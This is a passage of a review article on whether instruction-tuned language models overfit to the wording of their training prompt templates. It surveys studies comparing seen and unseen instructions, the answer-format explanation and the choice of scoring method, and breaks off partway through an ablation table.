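# Overfitting to Prompt Templates in Instruction-Tuned Language Models

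## Instruction tuning, prompt templates and what overfitting to them means

Instruction tuning is a stage of training in which a language model is trained on many tasks, each stated as a written instruction. Researchers usually produce these instructions in bulk from templates, which are fixed text patterns with slots for the data. The best-known early collections had only about ten templates per dataset. Template overfitting is the hypothesis that a model comes to depend on the wording of these templates, so it performs worse when the same request is phrased differently. Two alternative explanations are that models mainly learn the expected answer format, and that much of the apparent drop in performance comes from how researchers score the answers.

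### From pretraining to instruction tuning

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict missing or following tokens (words or pieces of words) in a very large body of text. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, started from a 137-billion-parameter model pretrained on a 2.49-trillion-token collection of web pages, code, dialogue and Wikipedia. A model at this stage continues the text it is given. It may follow a question with an answer or another question, since either could plausibly come next.

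Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples with known answers. In its older form, it trains a model for one task. For example, a model fine-tuned on labelled film reviews becomes good at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, but another task requires a separate fine-tuned model.

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning a model on many tasks at once, each phrased as an instruction, in the hope that it will follow instructions for tasks it was not trained on. To test this, Wei and colleagues grouped 62 datasets into 12 clusters by task type. For each test, they tuned their model, FLAN, on all but one cluster and measured its performance on the remaining one. A task excluded from tuning like this is called a held-out task.

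The FLAN experiments also tested whether the instructions themselves mattered. One version of the model was trained on only inputs and outputs, and another was trained with the dataset's name in place of the instruction. Both did substantially worse than FLAN on held-out tasks. Part of the benefit therefore comes from the text of the instructions, which raises the question of how far that benefit extends beyond the exact wording in the tuning set.

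### What a template does

Natural language inference is a common test task that shows the mechanism well. Each raw example has a premise, a hypothesis and a label. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if the premise leaves the matter open. Take an invented example with the premise "The bakery closes at noon on Sundays", the hypothesis "The bakery sells bread on Sunday evenings" and the label "contradiction". Three real templates turn it into three different training items:

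| Instruction given to the model | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| Suppose the bakery closes at noon on Sundays. Can we infer that "the bakery sells bread on Sunday evenings"? Yes, no, or maybe? | No |
| The bakery closes at noon on Sundays. Question: The bakery sells bread on Sunday evenings. True, False, or Neither? | False |
| Assume it is true that the bakery closes at noon on Sundays. Therefore, "the bakery sells bread on Sunday evenings" is guaranteed, possible, or impossible? | Impossible |

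The patterns come from the collection behind *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021), where a prompt consists of an input template that builds the instruction and a target template that builds the answer. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) expresses this as a function, T(X, Y) = (x, y), which takes a raw input X and label Y and returns an instruction x and an expected response y. Single-template tuning uses one such function per dataset, while multi-template tuning uses several, so the same raw example can appear in the tuning set under several wordings.

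### How the early collections came about

For FLAN, Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates by hand for each dataset. Most described the original task, but up to three per dataset reversed it, for instance by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging one. During tuning, each example used one of its dataset's templates, chosen at random. The instructions were typically a single sentence.

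The Public Pool of Prompts (P3) grew out of an open call to researchers. Sanh and colleagues report 36 contributors from 24 institutions in 8 countries, and a collection of 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets, an average of 11.7 per dataset. They tuned the T0 family of models on part of the collection. They asked for variety, and some contributors provided it. For example, one template for detecting duplicate questions casts the user as a Quora administrator who wants to know whether two posts can be merged.

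*PromptSource* (Bach, Sanh and colleagues, 2022) describes the tool that contributors used. A contributor browsed a dataset, wrote a template with placeholders for its fields, and immediately saw the result on real examples. The contributor then recorded details such as the valid answers and wrote further versions. Other contributors reviewed each template before it entered the pool. The guidelines asked for 5 to 10 prompts per dataset, or more, with varied formulations. Bach and colleagues wanted the pool to help settle whether training on varied prompts makes a model more consistent when the wording changes at test time, since the FLAN and T0 experiments had produced different results.

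The rules required the target to contain only the answer, without a lead-in such as "The answer is". Template writers had to list the valid answers in some of their instructions, because prompts without such a list had tended to do worse in early experiments. The rules also excluded templates that needed counting or numerical positions, so a model finding an answer in a passage had to copy the words rather than give their location. These rules are sensible, but they also gave the templates in the pool a recognisable shared style.

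Researchers still use the pool, but its templates are not all interchangeable. Sadrieh and Štefánik checked them by hand and removed those that changed the task or no longer fitted the data, leaving five of the eleven templates for HellaSwag, a sentence-completion dataset. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) gives an example of a template that no model could reasonably satisfy. The model must say what a question about the location of the Eiffel Tower is asking for, and the only answer counted as correct is "other location", a category name that does not appear in the prompt. Keeping such templates would have lowered every model's worst-template score and made all the models look more sensitive to wording than they are.

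### Wording, layout and answer format

Templates can differ in three ways, and many pairs of templates differ in all three at once.

The most obvious way prompt templates differ is in the wording of the instruction. For example, "Can we infer that" and "Are we justified in saying that" are two ways of asking the same question about a premise and a hypothesis.

Templates can differ in order and layout, meaning where the parts appear and what separates them. Sadrieh and Štefánik kept eight templates for COPA, a dataset about causes and effects. Most of these state the event first and then list two possible causes as bullet points. One starts with both causes in quotation marks, joined by "or", and then states the event.

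The answer format is the string that counts as correct. In P3, ANLI, another inference dataset, has fifteen templates. Eight expect "yes", "no" or "maybe", and the other seven use five other sets of words, including "always", "sometimes" and "never". Switching from one ANLI template to another can therefore change both the question and the expected answer words. If a model's score falls after the switch, the comparison cannot show which change was responsible.

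*When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (Choi, 2026) varies the instruction while keeping the answer format fixed. It tests models that judge whether a passage answers a search query, using ten instructions that all require the word "Relevant" or "Irrelevant". The shortest is little more than a bare question, while another spells out what to do in each case. Because the labels are fixed, differences in score come from how the instruction presents the task.

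### Two ways of scoring an answer

In forced-choice scoring, also called rank classification, the researcher lists the possible answers, computes the probability the model assigns to each, and takes the most probable one as the model's answer. The model doesn't have to generate any text. Sanh and colleagues evaluated T0 this way on every task that offered answer options.

Under free-generation scoring, the model writes an answer and the researcher compares it with the correct one, either strictly or leniently. In one experiment, Choi let the model write up to six tokens and accepted the output only if it began with the exact label, including the capital letter. Sadrieh used Rouge-L, a score between 0 and 1 based on the longest sequence of words that the output and the reference share in the same order.

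Strict matching and forced choice can score the same model differently. In the bakery example, suppose a model responds to the first instruction with "It cannot be, since the shop is shut by then". A strict match against "No" marks this wrong. Forced choice would probably mark the model right, because the model only has to give "No" a higher probability than "Yes" or "Maybe".

Wei and colleagues pointed out that under forced choice, a model that divides its probability among many ways of saying yes may give the single word "yes" less probability than "no". To fix this, they appended the word OPTIONS and a list of the permitted answers to every classification prompt, which added another fixed piece of layout to the tuning set. Sadrieh argues that forced choice can also hide sensitivity to wording, which makes the scoring method part of the dispute about how large the problem is.

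### Measuring the effect of wording

The common measures are easiest to see in a small invented case. Three test examples are each run under three templates, and each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

| | Template A | Template B | Template C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Example 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Example 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Template score** | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

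| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of the three template scores | 0.444 |
| Standard deviation | Square root of (0.222² + 0.111² + 0.111²) ÷ 2 | 0.192 |
| Interquartile range | Upper quartile 0.5 minus lower quartile 0.333 | 0.167 |
| Best-to-worst gap | 0.667 minus 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Local variance | Average of the variances within each row: 0.222, 0.222 and 0 | 0.148 |

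The mean estimates the score a user could expect from a typical wording, and Wei and colleagues reported it for FLAN. Choi defines instruction sensitivity as the standard deviation across equivalent instructions, calculated with n − 1 in the denominator, as in the table. Sanh and colleagues preferred the median with the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the scores. With only three templates, the quartiles depend on the interpolation method, so the table's interquartile range is illustrative. The gap between the best and worst scores is also called performance spread, the term *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2024) uses when reviewing earlier work.

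A small spread in accuracy across prompts does not by itself mean that a model is reliable, because the model may do badly on nearly all of them. Sanh and colleagues tested GPT-3, which had received no instruction tuning, on an inference dataset with ten prompts. One prompt reached 58.8% accuracy. The other nine gave results close to guessing, with a median of 52.96% and an interquartile range of only 1.28 points. Unlike the interquartile range, the gap between the best and worst prompts reflects the one good result, but it depends on only two templates and can only grow as a researcher adds more.

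The mean, standard deviation, interquartile range and best-to-worst gap are all calculated from the bottom row of the example table, which averages over the individual examples. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) objected to this in *ProSA*. Suppose the model had answered exactly one of the three examples correctly under each template, a different one each time. All three template scores would be 0.333, so the standard deviation and the gap would both be zero, even though every example would have flipped between right and wrong depending on the wording. The local variance would be 0.222, higher than in the original table.

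Sadrieh defines local variance as the variance across templates for each example, with the number of templates as the divisor, averaged over examples. The flaw in this measure is that an example the model gets wrong under every template, such as Example 3, contributes zero, as if the model were perfectly stable. He therefore prefers a conditional version restricted to examples that the model solves under at least one template, which here gives 0.222 instead of 0.148. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses a closely related measure from Zhuo and colleagues, the average absolute difference in score between every pair of prompts for the same question, which is 0.444 on the invented table. For right-or-wrong scores and a fixed number of templates, this measure is always a constant multiple of the local variance, so the two rank models the same way.

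Sadrieh measures how much dataset averages hide by comparing the gap between the best and worst templates on the whole dataset with the average gap on single examples. In the invented table these gaps are 0.333 and 0.667, so the dataset average hides half of the variation on single examples. Across eleven test datasets and four models, the hidden share averaged 54%. It exceeded 70% on ANLI and on WiC, a test of word meanings, but was 15% on HellaSwag because a few templates did badly on nearly every example. The statistic is probably too high when there are many templates, because one failure among fifteen is enough to give an example a wide gap. Still, the results give little support to the idea that some templates are good and others bad regardless of the example.

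None of these measures distinguishes one wrong answer from another. Example 3 would score the same whether the model gave one wrong answer three times or three different wrong answers, but Chatterjee and colleagues count only the repeated answer as a sign of low sensitivity.

### The hypothesis stated precisely

Call an instruction seen if its wording occurred in the tuning set and unseen if it did not. The hypothesis of template overfitting says that at equal meaning, seen instructions give better results than unseen ones, and that tuning is the cause. A proper comparison keeps the test examples, the answer format and the scoring method the same for both groups. It then requires

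(seen − unseen) after tuning > (seen − unseen) before tuning,

where each term is a mean score, and the left-hand side must be above zero. In an invented case, tuning lifts the score on seen wordings from 0.40 to 0.70 and on unseen wordings from 0.38 to 0.62. Both improve, so the tuning was worthwhile. The difference between them has grown from 0.02 to 0.08, and the hypothesis concerns the additional 0.06.

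The subtraction accounts for the possibility that seen instructions might work better on any model, since they come from collections that people wrote carefully and then reviewed. A comparison made only after tuning cannot rule this out. However, the measurement before tuning is sometimes uninformative. Sadrieh and Štefánik found that the smallest Llama model they tested averaged 0.051 Rouge-L before tuning, largely because it failed to follow the prompt format. When a model fails under every wording, its scores can hardly differ between wordings.

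Overfitting usually means that a model does well on its training examples and poorly on new ones. Here all the test examples are new, and only the familiarity of the instruction varies. This is hard to test on held-out tasks, because the model has seen no instructions written for them. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, avoided this problem by using general instructions that fit many tasks, such as a request to pick the right option or to choose one category for a text. For instructions seen in training, they took 50 for multiple-choice questions, 35 for sorting texts into categories and 18 for yes-or-no decisions from the 2022 version of the Flan collection, and 13, 8 and 7 respectively from P3. For unseen instructions, they recruited 36 graduate students in language processing and collected 319 in total.

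Whether a paraphrase means the same as the original is a matter of judgement in every such study. Choi had a language model draft the paraphrases, then checked them by hand for changes to the task. A paraphrase that is slightly vaguer or stricter than the original can change the score for reasons unrelated to familiarity.

Template overfitting also differs from plain instruction sensitivity, which can occur without any tuning. Sadrieh and Štefánik tested the base version of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, before doing any tuning of their own. It averaged 0.640 Rouge-L with the best template for each dataset and 0.191 with the worst. Their later tuning on a set of templates therefore cannot explain this gap.

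Much of the later evidence measures sensitivity to wording, which is only indirect evidence of overfitting. In Choi's main experiment, before any training on the search task, the smallest model's ranking score ranged from 0.2003 to 0.4754 across ten instructions, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.0905. Its developers had already instruction-tuned the model, so it cannot serve as an untuned baseline. Choi then subtracts this standard deviation from the one after training. Because all ten test instructions differed from the training instructions, the result shows whether the model became steadier across unseen wordings. It does not show whether the model does better with the wording used in training, since a model could score almost identically under every unseen instruction and still score markedly higher under the familiar one.

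## The view that models learn the wordings they were tuned on

### How a phrase could become a trigger

Instruction tuning trains a model to give the correct answer a higher probability after each training prompt, but it does not determine which part of the prompt the model relies on. Suppose every entailment example in a tuning set contains the phrase "Can we infer that". The model could use the meaning of the phrase to work out that it has to compare two statements. It could also use the phrase only as a marker of entailment examples and learn what kind of answer follows it. Both solutions fit the training data equally well. They differ only when a prompt uses another wording, such as "Does it follow that", because the marker is then missing.

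A collection with several templates per dataset still repeats each template many times. Wei and colleagues used ten templates per dataset, so a hypothetical dataset of 20,000 examples would contain each template about 2,000 times.

The idea also has a statistical form. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, call a template spuriously predictive in a domain, such as geography, when

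P(template | domain) ≫ P(template),

meaning that the template is much more frequent within the domain than in the training data as a whole. Take 62 datasets of equal size, each with ten templates of its own, and treat each dataset as a domain. One template covers a tenth of its dataset but only a 620th of the whole collection, a ratio of 62. Writing twenty templates per dataset halves both frequencies and leaves the ratio at 62. On this definition, extra wordings do not loosen the tie between wording and task unless different tasks share them.

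To see whether models learn such ties, Shaib and colleagues built 21,606 training examples from facts in Wikipedia, such as a city's country or a film's genre. Each type of fact had a single sentence pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. They fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, and measured how often it completed a fact correctly. The versions that had already been through instruction tuning gave these results:

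| Model size | Training wording | Paraphrase | Wording from another type of fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

The hypothesis predicts the loss under paraphrase. The last column is harder to interpret. Shaib and colleagues wrote every template as a neutral statement that two things are related, so that the words would give no hint of the subject. If a prompt states only that a person "is related to" something, the expected answer could be a birthplace, an occupation or a native language, and only the wording learned in training determines which. Using the wording as a code therefore helped the model answer correctly. The experiment shows that a model can learn such a code, but not that it would do so when the instruction states the task plainly.

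The sentence pattern alone was also not enough. When Shaib and colleagues kept the pattern of parts of speech but replaced the words with random ones, accuracy in the original domain fell to between 0.13 and 0.24.

In an older paper, *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested whether the phrase has to make sense. They trained models on small numbers of inference examples, using templates that either described the task properly or were misleading to various degrees. One misleading template asked whether there were lots of similar words in the hypothesis. Models trained with moderately misleading templates did about as well as those trained with proper instructions, whatever the number of examples. Models trained with extremely misleading templates did significantly worse with 8 to 128 examples. A wrong phrase could thus still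 serve as a marker, although its meaning made some difference.

### Seen and unseen instructions compared

The most direct evidence from widely used models comes from Sun and colleagues, who compared instructions seen in training with new ones written by graduate students. They tested five models from three families. Flan-T5, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, was tuned on the 2022 Flan collection. Alpaca, with 7 and 13 billion, was made by tuning LLaMA models on about 52,000 pairs of instructions and answers. T0++, an 11-billion-parameter model from the T0 family, was tuned on P3.

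Sun and colleagues tested the models on two benchmarks. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. BIG-bench Lite is a varied selection of tasks, of which they used 14. Eight are question-answering datasets, four require yes-or-no decisions, and two require a choice among several categories. The seen instructions were general ones from each model's own tuning set. The main comparison used 160 unseen instructions, with 20 general ones for MMLU and 10 for each BIG-bench task, and forced-choice scoring throughout.

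The table shows the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, from seen to unseen instructions. A negative number means accuracy was higher with the unseen instructions.

| Model | MMLU | Question answering | Yes-or-no | Multi-class | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion | 0.6 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 0.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 2.2 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 15.7 | 5.6 |
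| Alpaca, 13 billion | 0.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 14.0 | 5.2 |
| T0++, 11 billion | −0.2 | −0.7 | 11.4 | 0.6 | 2.8 |

Every model did worse overall with unseen instructions, and the difference was statistically significant for all except T0++. The gap persisted across the sizes of Flan-T5 that Sun and colleagues tried.

The study's text also gives two drops that are larger than its results table supports. The introduction reports a drop of 6.9 points for Flan-T5-XXL, the 11-billion-parameter model, but the table gives 2.2. The 6.9 figure appears in both the preprint by Sun and colleagues and the version they submitted to ICLR 2024. The text also puts the average drop at over five points, but the five overall figures average 3.8.

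Results also varied more across unseen instructions. For the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5, the standard deviation on question answering was 1.8 points across seen instructions and 8.5 across unseen ones. The most extreme case was a dataset in which the model chooses a description of a piece of code. The mean fell from 83.6% to 72.9%, and the standard deviation rose from 1.7 to 22.2 points. There were only ten unseen instructions, so a spread that wide probably means that a few failed badly and the rest did nearly as well as the seen ones.

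Sun and colleagues also tested summarisation, partly on datasets that had been in the tuning sets. If models learn to associate wordings with particular datasets, the effect should be largest on those datasets. With new instructions, the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 fell from 41.5 to 32.3 on CNN and Daily Mail articles by ROUGE-2, which measures the word pairs a summary shares with a reference. It lost only 0.4 on XSum, another news dataset. BERTScore, which uses another language model to compare meanings, stayed at 95.3 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. BERTScore generally varies little, but the contrast with ROUGE-2 suggests that the new instructions changed the phrasing or length of the summaries more than their content.

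### How concentrated the drops are

The overall figures weight the four categories equally, even though the multi-class category has only two datasets. On VitaminC, where the model judges a claim against a piece of evidence, the smaller Alpaca scored 51.4% with seen instructions and 18.1% with unseen ones. On the other dataset, where the model identifies the language of a text, it improved from 12.9% to 14.7%. Without VitaminC, the overall drop would be 1.3 points instead of 5.6 for the smaller Alpaca, and 0.9 instead of 5.2 for the larger one.

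VitaminC has three possible verdicts, so a model that merely failed to recognise the task and guessed should score about a third. The 18.1% score is well below that, which suggests that the model systematically preferred a wrong verdict, possibly because of how the new instructions named or arranged the options.

T0++ has a similar outlier in Winowhy, a dataset about the reasons for reading a pronoun in a certain way. The model scored 99.6% on Winowhy with seen instructions and 60.9% with unseen ones, while no other model exceeded 77% with either set. Without Winowhy, the overall drop for T0++ would be about half a point.

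Sun and colleagues write in their abstract that new phrasings "consistently" lower performance. That is true of each model's overall score, but less so of individual datasets. Across 75 model-dataset pairs (counting MMLU as one dataset), the mean score fell in 49, rose in 25 and stayed the same in one. A typical drop is a few points, but a small number are much larger.

### Wrong instructions that the model had seen

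If familiar wording matters more than its meaning, a familiar instruction for the wrong task might work better than a new instruction for the right one. Sun and colleagues tested this with the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 on seven BIG-bench datasets, using six kinds of instruction.

| Kind of instruction | In the tuning set? | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| For the most similar tuning task | Yes | 60.5 |
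| For a different task with the same output format | Yes | 57.4 |
| New, by the students | No | 56.8 |
| New, by the designer of the test task | No | 56.4 |
| For the most similar tuning task, with "not" added | Altered | 30.0 |
| Nonsense | No | 39.3 |

For language identification, for example, the wrong instruction asked which category a set of four words belonged to. Across the seven datasets, models did slightly better with such instructions than with the students' correct ones. Sun and colleagues inferred that models of this size may rely too heavily on having seen an instruction before.

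However, the margin was only 0.6 points, and the standard deviations of the two averages were 2.2 and 1.8. The wrong instructions scored higher on four datasets and lower on three. With the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5, the students' instructions did better, averaging 55.3%, compared with 52.2% for the wrong ones and 44.2% for the task designers'. A safer but still surprising reading is that a wrong but familiar instruction did about as well as a correct new one.

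The results for negated instructions limit this conclusion, because the model evidently used some of the meaning of its instructions, though not reliably. Adding "not" leaves nearly all of the familiar wording in place, so a model that responded only to the wording should have scored close to 60%. Accuracy fell to 30%. On a dataset about combining concepts, it fell from 78.0% to 11.2%, while a nonsense instruction gave 63.7%. To score that far below the nonsense result, the model must have been avoiding the correct answers, as the negated instruction required. On two of the seven datasets, negation made little difference.

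The wrong instructions also asked for the same form of output as the right ones, so they could have succeeded because of their familiar wording or because of the information they gave about the answer. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

### Distance from familiar instructions

Sun and colleagues also looked inside the model for a link between unfamiliarity and failure. Each layer of a language model turns a prompt into long lists of numbers, called representations. They took each instruction's representation from the next-to-last layer, at the point where the model produces its first token, and measured the straight-line distance from each unseen instruction to the nearest seen one.

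For the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5, accuracy dropped more in categories with a greater average distance. It fell by 0.5 points on MMLU (average distance 19.8), 2.0 on yes-or-no tasks (25.3), 2.8 on multi-class tasks (26.1) and 3.4 on question answering (37.9). In a finer analysis, performance fell by about 0.2% for each additional unit of distance, but this trend was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.08).

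The 3-billion-parameter model fits the pattern less well. Its distances for MMLU and question answering were almost identical, 22.2 and 22.4, but its drops were 0.6 and 3.0 points. The direction of causation is also uncertain. The representation at the first output token reflects both the instruction and the answer the model is about to give, so an instruction that leads to wrong answers for any reason would probably be far from the successful ones. Sun and colleagues nevertheless trained for closeness, adding a few trainable vectors in front of the prompt to bring the representations of equivalent instructions together.

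### Other differences between the two sets

The seen and unseen instructions differed in more than familiarity. Contributors to Flan and P3 wrote the seen instructions from those collections, while a language model generated Alpaca's. The students had about half an hour to write the unseen instructions for ten to fifteen tasks and settings. Sun and colleagues asked them for instructions that would work well on a list of models that included GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Wording that suits those models may not suit a much smaller Flan-T5, whether or not it has seen the wording before.

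Sun and colleagues also made the comparison only on tuned models, so without the same measurement from before tuning, they can't show that tuning caused the gap. It would have helped to also test Alpaca on Flan's instructions and Flan-T5 on Alpaca's. Most wordings would then be familiar to one model and new to the other, so any general advantage of better-written instructions would cancel out.

The seen instructions and the students' instructions also differed in generality. The seen ones were broad requests that fit many tasks, while the students wrote separate instructions for each BIG-bench task. The exception was MMLU, where the students also wrote general instructions and the gap almost disappeared. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the new MMLU instructions and the familiar ones, but the match in generality could explain part of it. In the six-way test, however,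 seen instructions for the most similar tuning task were specific, like the students', and still did 3.7 points better, which is some evidence against generality as the explanation.

For multiple-choice and classification tasks, the students could also choose the answer format, asking for either the text of an option or its letter or number. Some of the drop may therefore come from differences in answer format instead of wording.

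Worked examples in the prompt reduced the gap. On MMLU, the smaller Alpaca lost 2.2 points with unseen instructions when the prompt had no examples, 1.1 with one and 1.4 with three. For the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5, the loss fell from 0.6 to 0.2. An example shows what a correct answer looks like but doesn't make the instruction more familiar, so the smaller gap is consistent with some of the loss coming from uncertainty about what kind of answer to give. However, the gaps on MMLU were small to begin with, and the results depended considerably on which examples the prompt contained.

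Gu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect of examples in *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions*. They paraphrased the instructions given to a tuned T5 model or dropped words from them. According to Sun and colleagues' summary, the model was fairly robust when the prompt contained examples and quite sensitive when it did not. The study used one model family, one tuning dataset and 12 test tasks. Dropping words can also remove information, so these changes test more than the model's familiarity with the wording.

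### The same inputs in a familiar and an unfamiliar form

Ni, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models*, objected that earlier studies had not kept the input examples fixed between seen and unseen tasks. They used relation extraction, in which a model reads a sentence and names the relation between two people, places or organisations in it. Their six models had been tuned on question answering but not on relation extraction. An existing method rewrites each relation-extraction example as a multiple-choice question, so they could present the same sentences in either form. They used 1,000 sentences from each of four datasets, and four wordings for each form.

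On average, each of the six models did worse with the unfamiliar form. The loss in F1, a score that combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds, ranged from about 3 points for the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 to about 10 for the 11-billion version. Scores were higher with the familiar form in 18 of the 24 model-dataset pairs. On two datasets, the smaller Flan-T5 scored 3 to 4 points higher with the unfamiliar relation-extraction form. The other four exceptions come from SemEval, a dataset with 19 possible relations, where several models scored close to zero on the question-answering form.

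Holding the sentences constant did not isolate the effect of wording, because the two forms differ in much more than wording. In the question form, each option is a full sentence, such as one stating that Richard Gage is an employee of the American Institute of Architects. The relation form lists codes such as "per:employee_of". A model has to interpret the code before it can choose, which could lower accuracy even without any tuning. The question form is also "seen" only in a loose sense. The models had been tuned on question answering as a type of task, but Ni and colleagues wrote three of the four question wordings. The study is therefore better evidence about unfamiliar tasks than about unfamiliar phrasings.

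For both Flan-T5 models and T0++, scores varied more across the four wordings for relation extraction than for questions on all four datasets. With the 11-billion Flan-T5 on SemEval, the standard deviation was 3.0 for relation extraction and 0.1 for questions. Wording seems to affect these models less when their tuning covered the type of task well, even if the particular wording is new. Alpaca, Vicuna and WizardLM, whose tuning contained fewer conventional language tasks, showed no such pattern.

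### Single words as cues

A narrower version of the hypothesis holds that individual words in the templates become cues. Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Superfluous Instruction*, identified words characteristic of particular tasks in the FLAN templates, such as "question", "hypothesis" and "article". They then added a harmless phrase to an instruction, telling the model to answer "without generating unrelated text". They varied the phrase by replacing "unrelated" with near-synonyms and "text" with one of eight characteristic words.

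FLAN-UL2, with 20 billion parameters, was the most affected model. Its accuracy on MMLU was 53.1% with the standard instruction, 48.8% with the near-synonyms and 33.3% with the characteristic words. The accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 barely changed, at 47.1%, 46.8% and 45.8% respectively. The word "questions" lowered FLAN-UL2's score the most, by 35.1 points on average, which Suzuki and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the templates.

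The results for individual words do not follow the pattern this explanation suggests. By Suzuki and colleagues' own measure, "answers" is more characteristic of particular FLAN tasks than "sentences", but it lowered the score by 1.2 points, while "sentences" lowered it by 21.5. They also did not test models without FLAN tuning, which might also score lower with the same odd phrase. Because they scored by exact match, some of the drop may come from correct answers in an unexpected form.

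Shaib and colleagues looked for the effect in finished models using templates from Flan data. For tweets labelled by sentiment, they grouped templates by whether the model had answered correctly with the original wording, then compared synonym versions of the two groups. OLMo-2 with 7 billion parameters scored 0.85 on variants of the templates that had succeeded and 0.48 on variants of those that had failed. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36. Any model sensitive to wording would tend to do worse on close variants of templates that had already failed. The gap confirms that small changes of vocabulary often preserve a template's success or failure, but it does not show that training caused either.

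### What later studies measure instead

Researchers could compare seen and unseen instructions on T0++, Flan-T5 and Alpaca, which date from 2021 to 2023, because their tuning data was public. The tuning data for many later models is not public. Sun and colleagues left out Llama 2-Chat for that reason, and Shaib and colleagues call their GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they could not confirm that those models were trained on the Flan data.

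Later studies therefore often measure how much a model's score varies across equivalent instructions, without checking which of them the model has seen. But Choi points out that most comparisons involve different models, which may differ in pretraining, size and much else besides tuning. Choi's before-and-after comparison of a single model avoids that problem and works even when the model's earlier tuning data is secret. However, it does not test the training wording itself.

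## The view that models learn the answer format, not the instruction

In Sun and colleagues' experiment, a familiar instruction for the wrong task worked about as well as a new one for the right task. But both specified the same form of answer, which may have been all the model needed. According to the answer-format view, instruction tuning mainly teaches a model which answers are allowed and what they look like, such as answering a yes-or-no question with "yes" or "no" instead of continuing the text. On this view, the rest of the instruction has little effect, whether or not its wording is familiar.

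### Training without the task description

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested this view by removing the meaning from the training instructions. They used Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of more than 800 English tasks, each with a written definition and worked examples. They tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 model on 756 of the tasks and tested it on 119 others.

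For classification tasks, Kung and Peng cut each definition down to its labels. One original definition asks the model to find the sentence that makes a short story implausible and to answer 1 or 2. The simplified version is "Label: 1. Label: 2." For most other tasks, which call for free text, they removed the definition altogether. Models trained and tested this way did almost as well as models trained and tested with the full definitions, on both classification and free text. Kung and Peng found a similar result when they retrained a 3-billion-parameter T0 model on its own data. Its overall score was 60.7 with simplified prompts and 61.9 with the originals.

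In another experiment, each training prompt kept its definition but included a worked example with a wrong answer in the right format. With up to 50 training examples per task, this made almost no difference. With 200, the models trained on correct worked examples were slightly ahead. But wrong examples in the test prompts lowered every model's score. The largest drops were mostly on analogy tasks, such as completing "soda : can. water : ?", where the example shows what relation to look for.

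Every prompt in the definition experiment contained two correct worked examples, so a model could have worked out the task without the definition. The models trained on simplified definitions were also never given full ones. The result therefore shows that full definitions add little when the prompt already has labels and examples, but not that a model trained on full definitions ignores them. Alpaca, tested without further training, did make some use of full definitions. Simplifying them lowered its classification accuracy from 45.1% to 41.7% and its Rouge-L score on free text from 44.4 to 34.8.

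### A baseline that only guesses

Kung and Peng also compared the tuned model with a baseline that picks one of the valid labels at random. The table covers classification and multiple-choice tasks.

| System | Answers in a valid format | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned T5 | 27% | 12.8% |
| T5 tuned on one example per task | 97% | 43% |
| Random choice among valid labels | 100% | 42.6% |

Tuning raised the score by 30 points, but random guessing achieved nearly the same gain. The untuned model failed mostly because its answers were not valid labels, and one example per task was enough to correct this. An improvement over an untuned model is therefore poor evidence that a model understands instructions unless the tuned model also scores higher than random guessing.

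The tuned model matched the guessing baseline only when it was trained on fewer than five examples per task. With 200 examples per task, it reached 52%, about nine points above the baseline. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model tuned on the same collection reached 59%. There is also no equivalent baseline for free-text tasks. An average equal to chance does not prove that the model was guessing, since it could do well on some tasks and badly on others.

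Format errors can hide a model's ability to choose the right label. T0, for example, gave a valid label only 65% of the time and scored 34.0%, below the random baseline. When Kung and Peng restricted its output to the valid labels, it scored 51.3%. They did not report a score for the untuned T5 under the same restriction, so their results don't show how much of this ability existed before tuning.

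### Which parts of a definition matter

Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, used the same collection but removed one kind of content at a time. They sorted the text of every definition into eight categories, such as descriptions of the input, lists of labels and explanations of what the labels mean. They then retrained the models without a given category and tested them on held-out tasks with the same content missing. These are the Rouge-L scores of a 3-billion-parameter T5 on classification tasks:

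| Definition in training and testing | Score |
|---|---|
| Full definition | 70.8 |
| No description of the input | 64.9 |
| All words, in shuffled order | 64.1 |
| No label information | 55.3 |
| No definition | 55.6 |
| Only the label list and the task's category, domain and type of reasoning | 73.4 |

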